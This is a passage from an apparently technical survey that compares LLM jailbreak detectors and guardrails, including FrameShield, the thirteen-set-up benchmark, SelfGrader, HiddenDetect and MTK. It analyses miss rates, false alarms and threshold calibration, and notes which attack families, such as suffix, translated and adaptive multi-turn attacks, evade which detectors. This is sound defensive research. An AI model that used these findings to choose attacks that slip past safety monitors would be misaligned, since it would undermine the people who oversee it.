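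The ten listed contributions also add up to about 60, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a total of only about 2.2. Many smaller negative contributions, or the probe's constant, must have cancelled almost all of the 60. A reviewer who sees only the top ten can't tell how close the prompt came to passing.

These explanations describe a probe that uses autoencoder features, and an operator may prefer to run a different probe. On new datasets, the Llama version had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the probe on ordinary activations. But with Gemma, the autoencoder version was more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 68.3%, so a probe with better explanations is not always worse at detection.

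### FrameShield and new goals

A detector might depend less on its training topics if it separated what a prompt asks for from how the prompt presents the request. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) call these the goal and the framing. They built FrameShield on this distinction, though they do not discuss the studies by Fomin or by Wang and colleagues. A request for help cheating in an exam has the same goal whether the user asks directly or presents it as research for a film script.

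GPT-4.1 wrote variations of existing harmful and harmless prompts, some with the same goal in a new framing and others with a new goal in the same framing. This gave 6,269 prompts, including the plain requests. A small network learned to turn the protected model's activations into two lists of numbers. Training made the first lists of two prompts more similar if the prompts shared a goal, and the second lists more similar if they shared a framing. It also discouraged overlap between the two kinds of list and required that they jointly preserve the original activations.

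FrameShield uses only the framing list. It learns what is normal from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags a new prompt if its framing is more unusual than that of 95% of them. One version uses the model's last layer, and another uses the layer that best separates a sample of harmful and harmless prompts.

The separation between framing and goal is incomplete. For Llama 3 8B, differences in framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list and differences in goal accounted for 18%, so FrameShield may still respond to the goal. Farzam and colleagues argue that some overlap is necessary because not every goal makes sense in every framing.

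To test new goals, they left some categories of goal out of the harmless reference set and measured accuracy on those categories. They describe the changes as relatively small in most cases, which is fair, since 10 of the 16 changes across two versions of FrameShield and eight models were 8 percentage points or less. But the largest losses were serious, with the accuracy of the version that picks a layer falling from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna 13B. Accuracy rose in seven cases, by 3 to 11 points. New goals shouldn't make detection easier, so the categories probably differed in difficulty or in their share of attacks.

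This test is much narrower than leaving out a dataset. Farzam and colleagues trained the network on the full collection and withheld the goals only later, when they set the reference for normal framing. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the prompts for both familiar and new goals, using the same instructions, so any of its stylistic habits that helped the detector on familiar goals would help it on new ones too.

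A new attack family would be a harder test for FrameShield in particular, because it would probably change the framing, which the detector depends on, as well as the goal, which it is meant to ignore. Researchers could test this by withholding every prompt that uses one kind of framing, such as a film script, from both the network's training data and the reference set. They would also need to include harmless film-script requests in the test, to check that FrameShield was not just flagging the unfamiliar format.

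## A benchmark of thirteen guardrail set-ups on the same hardware

Studies of individual detectors are hard to compare because each team picks its own attacks, harmless prompts and processors. For their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues tested nine detectors under one set of conditions. Three can check either the prompt or the response, and a fourth comes in two versions, which makes thirteen set-ups. All ran on the same type of data-centre GPU and protected one of two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B.

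Six of the detectors have come up already: a perplexity filter, Prompt Guard, Llama Guard, GuardReasoner, GradSafe and Gradient Cuff. The other three work as follows:

- SmoothLLM, mentioned above as a comparison for Gradient Cuff, changes 10% of the characters in each copy of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the model's answers are refusals.
- SelfDefend runs a second language model alongside the protected one. Its "direct" version looks for a harmful part of the prompt, and its "intent" version first summarises what the user wants.
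- WildGuard is a guard model that judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

The first of the nine attacks was a set of 1,000 jailbreaks that users had written by hand. Two attacks used automated searches to optimise prompts, one producing gibberish and the other readable text. Two had a language model compose or alter prompts. Two disguised the request, one by splitting it into pieces and the other by putting it in Bengali. The last two took place over several turns. Six of the nine attacks used the same 100 harmful requests, so a difference of a point or so between two set-ups could easily be due to chance.

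### Why attack success and miss rate differ

GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack that passed the detector counted as a success only if the answer got a 5. A prompt detector's miss rate doesn't depend on the answer, so

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed attacks that draw a harmful answer

Llama-3-8B refuses many attacks on its own, which keeps the second factor small. Prompt Guard, for example, missed all 315 Bengali prompts, yet only 4.4% of them succeeded, the same share as with no detector. The protection came entirely from the model, though the 4.4% figure alone might suggest that Prompt Guard had helped.

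For detectors that read responses, Wang and colleagues count a miss only when a harmful response gets through, so the miss rate equals the attack success rate. Not counting refusals as misses makes sense, but it means that a response detector that never flagged anything would have a miss rate of only 23.7%, the rate at which attacks succeed against Llama-3-8B with no detector. The miss rates of prompt and response detectors are therefore not comparable.

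The table gives averages over the nine attacks for Llama-3-8B. The false-alarm rates are for OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These rates are approximate because they are calculated backwards from the scores in the published heatmap, assuming that the perplexity filter raised no false alarms. Delay and memory are scored from 0 for the worst of the thirteen set-ups to 1 for the best.

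| Set-up | Attack success | Miss rate | False alarms | Delay score | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 23.7% | – | – | – | – |
| GuardReasoner, prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| GuardReasoner, responses | 14.1% | 14.1% | 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.3% | 35.2% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 26.9% | 10% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 15.0% | 36.1% | 9% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
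| WildGuard, responses | 15.8% | 15.8% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| SelfDefend, direct | 16.0% | 42.5% | 22% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 2% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 64.0% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 22.5% | 22.5% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard, prompts | 22.7% | 70.4% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 95.8% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.99 |

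GuardReasoner had the lowest attack success rate, but WildGuard came within a percentage point of it without writing out any reasoning. That fits Na's finding that reasoning adds little to a guard model's accuracy. Llama Guard barely helped in either position. Its miss rate on responses was 22.5%, compared with 23.7% with no detector.

Prompt Guard's miss rate varied widely around its average. It caught every hand-written jailbreak and every prompt from one model-written attack, but missed 94% to 100% of the prompts from five other attacks. The hand-written jailbreaks came from a public collection, so Prompt Guard's training data may have included them or similar prompts. The benchmark does not separate attacks that a detector's developers had seen from those they had not, so it is weak evidence of how well detectors catch unseen attacks.

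The performance of the two gradient methods also depended heavily on which model they protected. With Vicuna instead of Llama, GradSafe's miss rate rose from 64.0% to 99.5% and Gradient Cuff's from 26.9% to 57.2%, while GuardReasoner's miss rate on prompts barely changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training. That would make sense if GradSafe's score reflects the model's tendency to refuse, though a threshold that suits Llama but not Vicuna could have the same effect. The gradient methods therefore worked worst on the model that most needed protection, since about 62% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded without a detector.

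### The attack that nearly always succeeded

One multi-turn attack succeeded 91% of the time with no detector and more than 90% of the time against eleven of the thirteen set-ups. The exceptions were SmoothLLM, at 85%, and Gradient Cuff, at 64%. With Vicuna, the attack's success rate against Gradient Cuff was 93%.

In this attack, several language-model agents plan a conversation, carry it out and revise their messages when they fail. They can spread the harmful request over several messages, which makes the attack hard to catch for a detector that reads one prompt at a time. The agents' ability to adapt probably matters more than this spreading, because the attack still succeeded 95% or 96% of the time against three set-ups that read the response along with the conversation. The other multi-turn attack, which used the same 600 prompts against every set-up, succeeded 22.7% of the time with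 no detector and 10.7% with GuardReasoner on responses. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

This one attack accounts for about three quarters of GuardReasoner's average attack success rate on prompts. Over the other eight attacks, the average is 15.2% with no detector and 3.7% with GuardReasoner, a much larger reduction than over all nine. Leaving the attack out also reverses the order of Gradient Cuff and Prompt Guard, which then average 8.6% and 7.0%.

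### Delay, memory and false alarms

Suppose the protected model takes 4 seconds to answer and a detector takes 0.3. A prompt detector adds 0.3 seconds if it runs before the model, or nothing if it runs while the model is generating. If it flags the prompt, the user gets a refusal after 0.3 seconds instead of an answer after 4, so the extra delay is −3.7 seconds. A response detector can't start until the answer is complete, so it always adds its own running time, and it usually has more text to read. Wang and colleagues tested three detectors on both prompts and responses, and all three were slower on responses.

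Most set-ups added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner was slow even on prompts because it writes out its reasoning, and Gradient Cuff was slow because it generates many extra replies.

This way of measuring delay also makes detectors look faster when they raise false alarms. SelfDefend's direct version flags about 22% of the OR-Bench prompts, and each refusal that arrives early lowers its average response time. A fairer measure would use only the harmless prompts that a detector lets through.

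The memory results depend on how the researchers ran each detector. Their perplexity filter used a separate model with 7 billion parameters instead of reusing the protected model's token probabilities, so it needed about as much memory as Llama Guard. Gradient Cuff needed almost no extra memory, whereas Hu and colleagues had measured an increase of 16 gigabytes. Generating the replies a few at a time instead of all at once would explain the difference and would also make the detector slower. GradSafe loads no second model, but its gradients took up more memory than Llama Guard.

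Checking responses cut the false alarm rate from about 12% to 2% for WildGuard, 10% to 2% for GuardReasoner and 5% to 1% for Llama Guard. A question that sounds dangerous often has a clearly harmless answer, and only a response detector checks that answer. Part of the improvement may be an artefact of how the benchmark counts false alarms. If Llama itself refuses a harmless question, the response detector passes the refusal and the benchmark records no false alarm, even though the user gets no help.

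### Recomputing the composite score

Wang and colleagues combine five measures into one composite score: attack success, miss rate, delay, memory and false alarms. They first rescale each measure,

score = (worst value − detector's value) / (worst value − best value)

and then average the five results. For Prompt Guard's attack success rate, this gives (30.3 − 16.3) / (30.3 − 13.5) = 0.83. Its other four scores are 0.44, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.89, and the average of all five is also 0.83, the highest of any set-up.

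Prompt Guard ranks first largely because it needs few computing resources. Two of the five measures are about resource use, and they count as much as attack success and miss rate. The next table averages only the published heatmap's scores for miss rate and false alarms, and lists the seven set-ups with the highest averages.

| Set-up | Composite score | Composite rank | Misses and false alarms only | New rank |
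|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, responses | 0.57 | 11 | 0.96 | 1 |
| WildGuard, responses | 0.78 | 4 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 0.79 | 2 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.71 | 5 | 0.70 | 4= |
| GuardReasoner, prompts | 0.51 | 13 | 0.70 | 4= |
| SelfDefend, intent | 0.79 | 3 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 |

Prompt Guard drops from first to seventh, and GuardReasoner on responses rises from eleventh to first. The new ranking is also biased, because the definition of a miss favours response detectors. Attack success is defined the same way for every set-up, and ranking by it instead of the miss rate still puts GuardReasoner on responses first, with WildGuard on responses second and Prompt Guard third. GuardReasoner's lead on accuracy therefore looks reliable, while Prompt Guard's position depends on the choice of measure.

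Worse, a response detector that never flags anything would rank first on the composite score. Its attack success and miss rates would both be 23.7%, and it would add no delay, use no memory and raise no false alarms. Its five scores would be about 0.39, 0.88, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.85.

The rescaling also makes each score depend on which other detectors are in the test. Without GuardReasoner, Gradient Cuff would be the slowest, and its delay score would fall from 0.24 to 0 even though its actual delay was the same. An operator would do better to set limits on delay, memory and false alarms, and then compare attack success among the detectors that meet them.

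### The explainability column

The survey's yes-or-no mark for explainability, which perplexity filters and Llama Guard share, also goes to GradSafe, Gradient Cuff, SmoothLLM, SelfDefend and AutoDefense.

These detectors give a reviewer very different information. SelfDefend can identify the part of the prompt it flagged, which a reviewer can check quickly. SmoothLLM can show how many altered copies of the prompt led to a refusal. GradSafe gives only a similarity to the gradients of two reference prompts. Self Defense asks a model whether its own answer is harmful and then has it explain the verdict. The survey describes these explanations but does not give the method the mark.

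The mark also can't show whether a stated reason affected the verdict, and Wang and colleagues didn't test this. They warn that more interpretable detectors might give attackers new ways to attack or make reasoning errors, and both risks would be worth testing too.

### SelfGrader and a second set of timings

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tested most of the same detectors on a different type of GPU, along with a new detector, also called SelfGrader. SelfGrader asks a language model, by default the protected model itself, to grade a prompt from 0 to 100. It averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one as the next token, so the model doesn't have to output a grade. If the model gives a probability of 60% to the grade 80 and 40% to the grade 55, the average is 70.

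It does this twice, once for how malicious the prompt is (s₊) and once for how benign it is (s₋), and combines the results:

score = ½ s₊ + ½ (100 − s₋)

With s₊ = 70 and s₋ = 20, the score is 75, and SelfGrader flags anything above 50. The instructions include graded examples, and removing them raised the average miss rate from 2.5% to 70.3%.

The table shows the results for detectors that check prompts for Llama-3-8B. The miss rates are averages over six of the nine attacks.

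| Detector | Time per query | Extra memory | Miss rate | False alarms, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGrader | 0.77 s | 0.6 GB | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard | 0.71 s | 22.2 GB | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| GradSafe | 3.23 s | 50.6 GB | 62.9% | 3.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.28 s | 1.1 GB | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 11.90 s | 15.3 GB | 24.1% | 9.6% |
| Gradient Cuff | 39.76 s | 1.8 GB | 7.7% | 10.0% |

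SelfGrader uses little memory because it needs no second model, and little time because it generates no text. Its accuracy is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tried different settings on the same hand-written jailbreaks and OR-Bench prompts used in their main results, so those jailbreaks don't test it on unseen attacks. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the weight given to the malicious grade. Lowering that weight from 0.5 to 0.4 cut false alarms from 6.3% to 1.1% but raised the miss rate on the hand-written jailbreaks from 1.3% to 36.9%. With Vicuna, SelfGrader missed 55% of these jailbreaks even at the usual weight.

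Prompt Guard's computation can't account for its 10-second time. For a 512-token prompt, a model with 86 million parameters needs roughly 90 billion operations, which a modern GPU can do in about a hundredth of a second. Wang and colleagues found Prompt Guard's delay negligible. The test software probably caused the 10 seconds, for example by reloading the model for each query. Running every detector on the same hardware does not guarantee that each one runs efficiently.

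Miss rates on responses are even less comparable. Zhang and colleagues count every response that passes as a miss, including refusals, and report an average miss rate of 91.6% for GuardReasoner across six attacks. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the average for the same attacks is 3.7%. Neither figure gives the share of harmful responses that GuardReasoner failed to flag, which an operator would want to know.

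The two studies also disagree about multi-turn attacks. In the newer test, the adaptive attack again succeeded 91% of the time with no detector, but 1% of the time against Gradient Cuff and never against Prompt Guard. In the other multi-turn attack, Prompt Guard missed none of the prompts when it protected Llama, 41% with Vicuna and all of them with Qwen2.5-7B. These rates should match, because the prompts were the same each time and Prompt Guard doesn't use the protected model's internals. They may differ because the detector sometimes received the model's earlier replies along with the prompts. None of these multi-turn results is reliable enough to choose a detector by.

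Zhang and colleagues confirmed the suspicion that Gradient Cuff rejects some kinds of ordinary question. With Llama, it flagged 15% of school mathematics problems and 51% of programming tasks, but with Qwen2.5-7B it flagged none of either.

### The missing families

Wang and colleagues list AutoDefense and several detectors based on hidden states in their survey, but they did not test any activation probes or multi-agent screens. The benchmark therefore leaves out the family that probably needs the least compute and one of those that need the most. Zhang and colleagues did not test either family.

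Security Cube partly fills the gap. Xu, Hu and colleagues introduced this benchmark in May 2026 in another survey, *SoK*. It covers 13 attacks and five defences. Two of the defences, Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard, are detectors in the sense used here. Hidden State Guard classifies prompts by a model's internal representations. The other three defences change the model's training, its standing instructions or its finished answers.

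Security Cube measures the relative reduction in attack success,

defence success = (success without defence − success with defence) / success without defence

so a defence that cuts attack success from 40% to 10% scores 75%. Averaged over the 13 attacks, Hidden State Guard scored 92% with Llama-3-8B and 88% with a Mistral model, while Llama Guard scored 58% and 69%. Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96% of the otherwise successful attacks of eleven types. It did much worse on a multi-turn attack (46% and 32%) and on requests in other languages (49% and 20%).

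These results are promising for detectors that use internal representations, but the benchmark measures false alarms only indirectly, by checking whether a defence lowers the model's accuracy on tasks such as logic, arithmetic and questions about American football. A detector could pass that check and still flag many harmless questions about medicine or computer security.

| Detector | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra time |
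|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.23 s |
| Llama Guard | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.82 s |

Hidden State Guard uses more compute than the Gemini probes because it runs the prompt through an additional 7-billion-parameter model and then through a classifier. Its time of 3.23 seconds therefore doesn't indicate how long a probe on the protected model would take.

The closest evidence on multi-agent screens comes from another part of Security Cube, where Xu and colleagues compared automated judges that decide whether an attack has succeeded. A multi-agent judge had an F1 score of 0.99 against human labels, and Llama Guard had 0.90. But Llama Guard was 47 times as fast and used one eighteenth of the tokens. The judges were given the attacker's original goal, which a deployed detector has to infer, so a multi-agent screen would probably be less accurate than this judge.

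## Detection of twelve attack types at a strict false-alarm limit

The 2025 benchmark tested each detector at a single setting and left out activation probes. In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues compared four detectors that use a model's internals: a linear probe, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). They tested each at fixed false-alarm limits of 5% and 1%. They also ran a windowed perplexity filter to see whether a much simpler method would catch different attacks.

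The protected models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The twelve attack families include gibberish strings and readable prompts from automated searches, requests translated into a rarely used language, requests split into pieces, prompts written by another model, and jailbreaks that users wrote by hand. One family, called the suffix attack below, combines a fixed template with an added string of tokens. Most families have 500 prompts, but the three that use persuasion have only 19, 37 and 44. Persuasion still makes up a quarter of every twelve-family average.

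Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect, and to rewrite GradSafe for every model except Llama-2. They therefore warn against reading their results as a ranking of detectors.

### HiddenDetect

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for models that accept images. Before the model writes anything, the detector checks whether it is inclined to refuse.

At each layer ℓ, HiddenDetect takes the activations of the prompt's last token and converts them into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, using the same matrix that the model uses to choose its next token. This gives a list of scores, hₗ. A second list, r, has a 1 for each of 20 tokens typical of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous", and a 0 for all others. The refusal signal at that layer is the cosine similarity of the two lists, the same measure that GradSafe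 applies to gradients:

Fₗ = cos(hₗ, r)

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "sure", so r = (1, 1, 0, 0). A prompt with scores (2, 2, 1, 0) has a refusal signal of 0.94, and one with scores (0, 1, 2, 2) has 0.24. HiddenDetect adds up the signal over the layers that best separate six harmful examples from six harmless ones, and flags the prompt if the total is above a threshold. For the image model LLaVA, these were layers 16 to 29.

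On LLaVA, HiddenDetect averaged an AUROC of 0.922 across four test sets, compared with 0.798 for GradSafe. But Jiang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks produce a weaker and later refusal signal than plain harmful requests. An attack that suppresses the signal completely should therefore get past the detector.

### How MTK works

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the SelfGrader team) introduced MTK. The method is based on the idea that a jailbreak starts from a harmful request but ends with the model treating it as acceptable, so the model's activations should resemble those for harmful prompts at some layers and those for harmless prompts at others.

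MTK needs a bank of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts, with no jailbreaks among the harmful ones. It stores the activations of each reference prompt's last token at every layer. When a new prompt x arrives, MTK sorts all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by their distance from x. It finds the k closest harmless ones, b₁ to bₖ, and averages their positions in the sorted list:

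rankₗ(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ positionₗ(bⱼ)

With the default k = 10, the lowest rank is 5.5, which occurs when the ten closest reference prompts are all harmless. The rank rises as more harmful prompts come ahead of the harmless ones.

The next table shows an invented example with three layers, k = 2 and six reference prompts. H stands for a harmless prompt and M for a malicious one. Prompts appear in order, closest first.

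| Layer | Harmless question: order | Rank | Jailbreak: order | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H H M H M M | 1.5 | M M H M H H | 4 |
| 2 | H H H M M M | 1.5 | M M M H H H | 4.5 |
| 3 | H M H H M M | 2 | H M H M H M | 2 |

The two prompts have the same rank at the third layer, so that layer alone could not separate them. MTK uses the whole sequence of ranks, which is (1.5, 1.5, 2) for one prompt and (4, 4.5, 2) for the other.

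An isolation forest then scores the sequence. The forest is a set of decision trees, 500 by default, that divide the sequences of harmless prompts at random values until each sequence is alone. An unusual sequence tends to be isolated after fewer splits, so it gets a higher score. The threshold is a quantile of harmless prompts' scores, as in ordinary calibration.

MTK takes little compute, though more than a linear probe. With 32 layers of 4,096 activations, the bank contains about 210 million numbers, or 420 megabytes at two bytes each. Comparing a prompt with the whole bank takes roughly 600 million operations, about 0.02% of the number a 7-billion-parameter model uses to process a 200-token prompt.

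### The developers' results

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on the same four models with ten types of attack. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 across the models, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack.

On Llama-2, with a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of gibberish-string attacks. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, while SelfDefend flagged 55%. The 2% figure makes MTK look somewhat better than it is, because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the same collection as the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues also trained the other detectors on OR-Bench prompts. This lowered their false alarms on such prompts, but most then caught fewer attacks.

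The published results for stricter limits cover only gibberish-string attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, MTK caught 74% of them and HiddenDetect caught 52%. At 0.1%, MTK caught 19% and HiddenDetect caught 3%.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues first set each detector's threshold in the usual way, aiming for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions that people wrote for training models. On harmless messages from real users in the ToxicChat collection, MTK's false-alarm rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the model. The linear probe, GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

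A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance would seldom push the false-alarm rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. A larger sample would not have solved the problem. MTK thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than those from Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also changed little.

The main cause is that Dolly prompts score lower than real messages, so a threshold that only 5% of Dolly prompts exceed is too low for real traffic. For MTK and the probe, Dolly was also a source of harmless reference data, which may have made its prompts look especially normal.

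Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. These are the results for Llama-3:

| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Average detection, Dolly threshold | Average detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 11.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
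| HiddenDetect | 6.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% |

Part of MTK's drop comes from a threshold that turned out stricter than intended, with 3.2% false alarms instead of 5%. But much of its detection under the Dolly threshold depended on flagging too many ordinary users. Switching from the Dolly threshold to the ToxicChat threshold also explains most of the difference from MTK's original results. On Llama-2, the Dolly threshold caught 39 of 42 gibberish-string attacks (93%), close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues reported, while the ToxicChat threshold caught 18.

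Biswas's tests showed the same problem in text classifiers. On harmless prompts containing words common in injections, the thresholds he had set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 46% for ProtectAI's detector. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar shift in a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector's average score on clean prompts ranged from 0.68 for summarisation to 0.83 for mathematics, while prompts with the trigger averaged far below both. It still separated clean prompts from triggered ones, but a threshold set on one kind of traffic was wrong for another. *SpecGuard* recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic from the service.

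An operator also needs enough of that traffic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest sample that can support a limit α. The strictest threshold a sample offers is its highest score. With m independent harmless messages, the probability that even this threshold allows more than α false alarms is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this probability below δ requires

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

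With δ = 5%, a 5% false-alarm limit requires at least 59 messages, and a 1% limit requires at least 299. At these minimum sizes, the detector can flag only messages that score above every message in the sample.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one message means a single turn or a whole conversation. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate checks every turn of a 20-turn conversation, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless conversations at least once.

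### Detection at a 1% limit

With thresholds set on real users' messages for a 1% false-alarm rate, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Each cell below gives averages over the twelve attack families, first the AUROC and then the detection rate at the 1% limit.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 / 12.5% | 0.962 / 17.4% | 0.943 / 16.0% | 0.912 / 36.9% |
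| Linear probe | 0.950 / 36.3% | 0.938 / 41.6% | 0.881 / 28.6% | 0.889 / 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 / 22.0% | 0.947 / 20.0% | 0.786 / 17.8% | 0.806 / 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 / 7.9% | 0.591 / 1.2% | 0.626 / 0.8% | 0.930 / 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 / 17.1% | 0.595 / 16.0% | 0.588 / 12.3% | 0.521 / 8.5% |

With false alarms limited to 1%, the linear probe caught more than twice as many attacks as MTK on Llama-3, even though MTK's AUROC there was the highest of any detector on any model. The probe, the simplest of the internal detectors, also did best on Llama-2 and Mistral. MTK did best on Vicuna, but its false-alarm rate there was 2%, twice the limit. Windowed perplexity had an AUROC not far above chance, but at the 1% limit it caught more attacks than MTK did on Llama-2.

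HiddenDetect's results varied most between models. It was strongest on Vicuna, possibly because Jiang and colleagues chose layers 16 to 29 using LLaVA, which is built on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues kept those layers for all four models and found a similar pattern, with an average AUROC of 0.895 on Vicuna and 0.584 on Llama-3.

A probe can have a high detection rate at a strict false-alarm limit. The selected Gemini probe caught nearly all published jailbreaks with few false alarms, but it only had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe in the newer study had to cover every kind of harm, and its training data had no examples of most of the attack families.

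### How a high AUROC can accompany a near-zero detection rate

Detection rates vary widely across the twelve attack families, which the averages don't show. The next table lists MTK's detection rates for six of the families at the 5% false-alarm limit. AUROC was at least 0.85 for all six.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
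| Translated request | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| Readable prompt from an automated search | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| Request split into pieces | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Prompt written by another model | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Hand-written jailbreak | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |

The suffix attack on Llama-2 shows how this can happen. At one threshold, MTK caught 57 of 500 attacks (11.4%) and flagged 27 of 500 harmless messages (5.4%). Lowering the threshold until it flagged 38 harmless messages (7.6%) allowed it to catch all 500 attacks.

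Every attack therefore scored higher than at least 462 of the 500 harmless messages, which guarantees an AUROC of at least 462/500, or 0.924. The measured value was 0.942. But 443 of the attacks fell in the narrow gap between the two thresholds, below the 27 highest-scoring harmless messages. As in the earlier invented AUROC example, a few high-scoring harmless messages determine the threshold.

At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, the detector would catch every suffix attack on Llama-2. But a small change in the calibration sample could shift the threshold enough that a single test might give almost any detection rate. On Llama-3 the detector missed nearly all of them, and that result was more stable.

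Other misses would remain even if the false-alarm limit were relaxed a little. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of only 0.09 for the suffix attack on Llama-3, which means that it nearly always scored the attacks below harmless messages. Jiang and colleagues' finding about weakened refusal signals would predict such low scores if this attack suppresses the signal almost completely.

Low detection despite a high AUROC was common. At the 5% false-alarm limit, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one attack family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a detection rate below 20%. Nine combinations still did when the suffix attack was excluded, eight of them because of translated requests.

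Gao found a similar gap in monitors that predict whether an AI agent will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. The AUROC is calculated over individual attempts, while each case groups up to ten attempts at one task. Two other monitors in the same test had false-alarm rates of 19% to 20% at thresholds meant for 10%, so calibration failed there as well.

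### Attacks that perplexity catches and internal detectors miss

At the 1% false-alarm limit, windowed perplexity caught every suffix attack on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, while none of the four internal detectors caught more than 0.2%. On Vicuna, windowed perplexity caught only 25%, but still more than any internal detector did.

The two kinds of detector could usefully run together. On Llama-3, the linear probe averaged 41.6% detection and caught no suffix attacks. Suffix attacks are one of the twelve families, so adding windowed perplexity would raise the average by at least 8.3 percentage points (100/12), to about 50%. The combined false-alarm rate would be at most 1.4%, the sum of the two measured rates.

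The suffix attack alone accounts for about half of the filter's average detection rate on Llama-2 and Llama-3, and about two thirds on Mistral, because the filter misses most fluent jailbreaks.

Among the internal detectors, GradSafe caught 81% of suffix attacks on Llama-2 at the 5% false-alarm limit, while MTK caught 11% and the linear probe 0.2%. On Mistral, MTK caught 100%, the probe 47% and GradSafe 1%. An operator therefore can't tell from results on one model which detector will catch a given attack on another.

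### Changing MTK's reference prompts

MTK's output depends on the reference prompts in its bank. Zhang and colleagues tried several sources of reference prompts on Llama-2 and got an average AUROC of 0.880, with a low of 0.818. They describe performance as consistently strong, but average AUROC can stay fairly steady while detection of particular attack families changes completely.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, each selecting a different bank. On Mistral, detection of the suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100%. The range was the same when they changed only the bank and kept the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings fixed. The seed in MTK's released code gave the best average AUROC of the 50 on three models and the second best on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose that seed, but results from it alone make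 MTK look better than a typical seed would.

They then deliberately replaced 200 of the bank's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the form of the suffix attack, none of them from the test, and set a new threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each cell gives the detection rate for the suffix attack, then the average rate for the other eleven families, both at the 5% limit. All figures are averages over three banks, so the first row differs from the results for the released seed.

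| Reference prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
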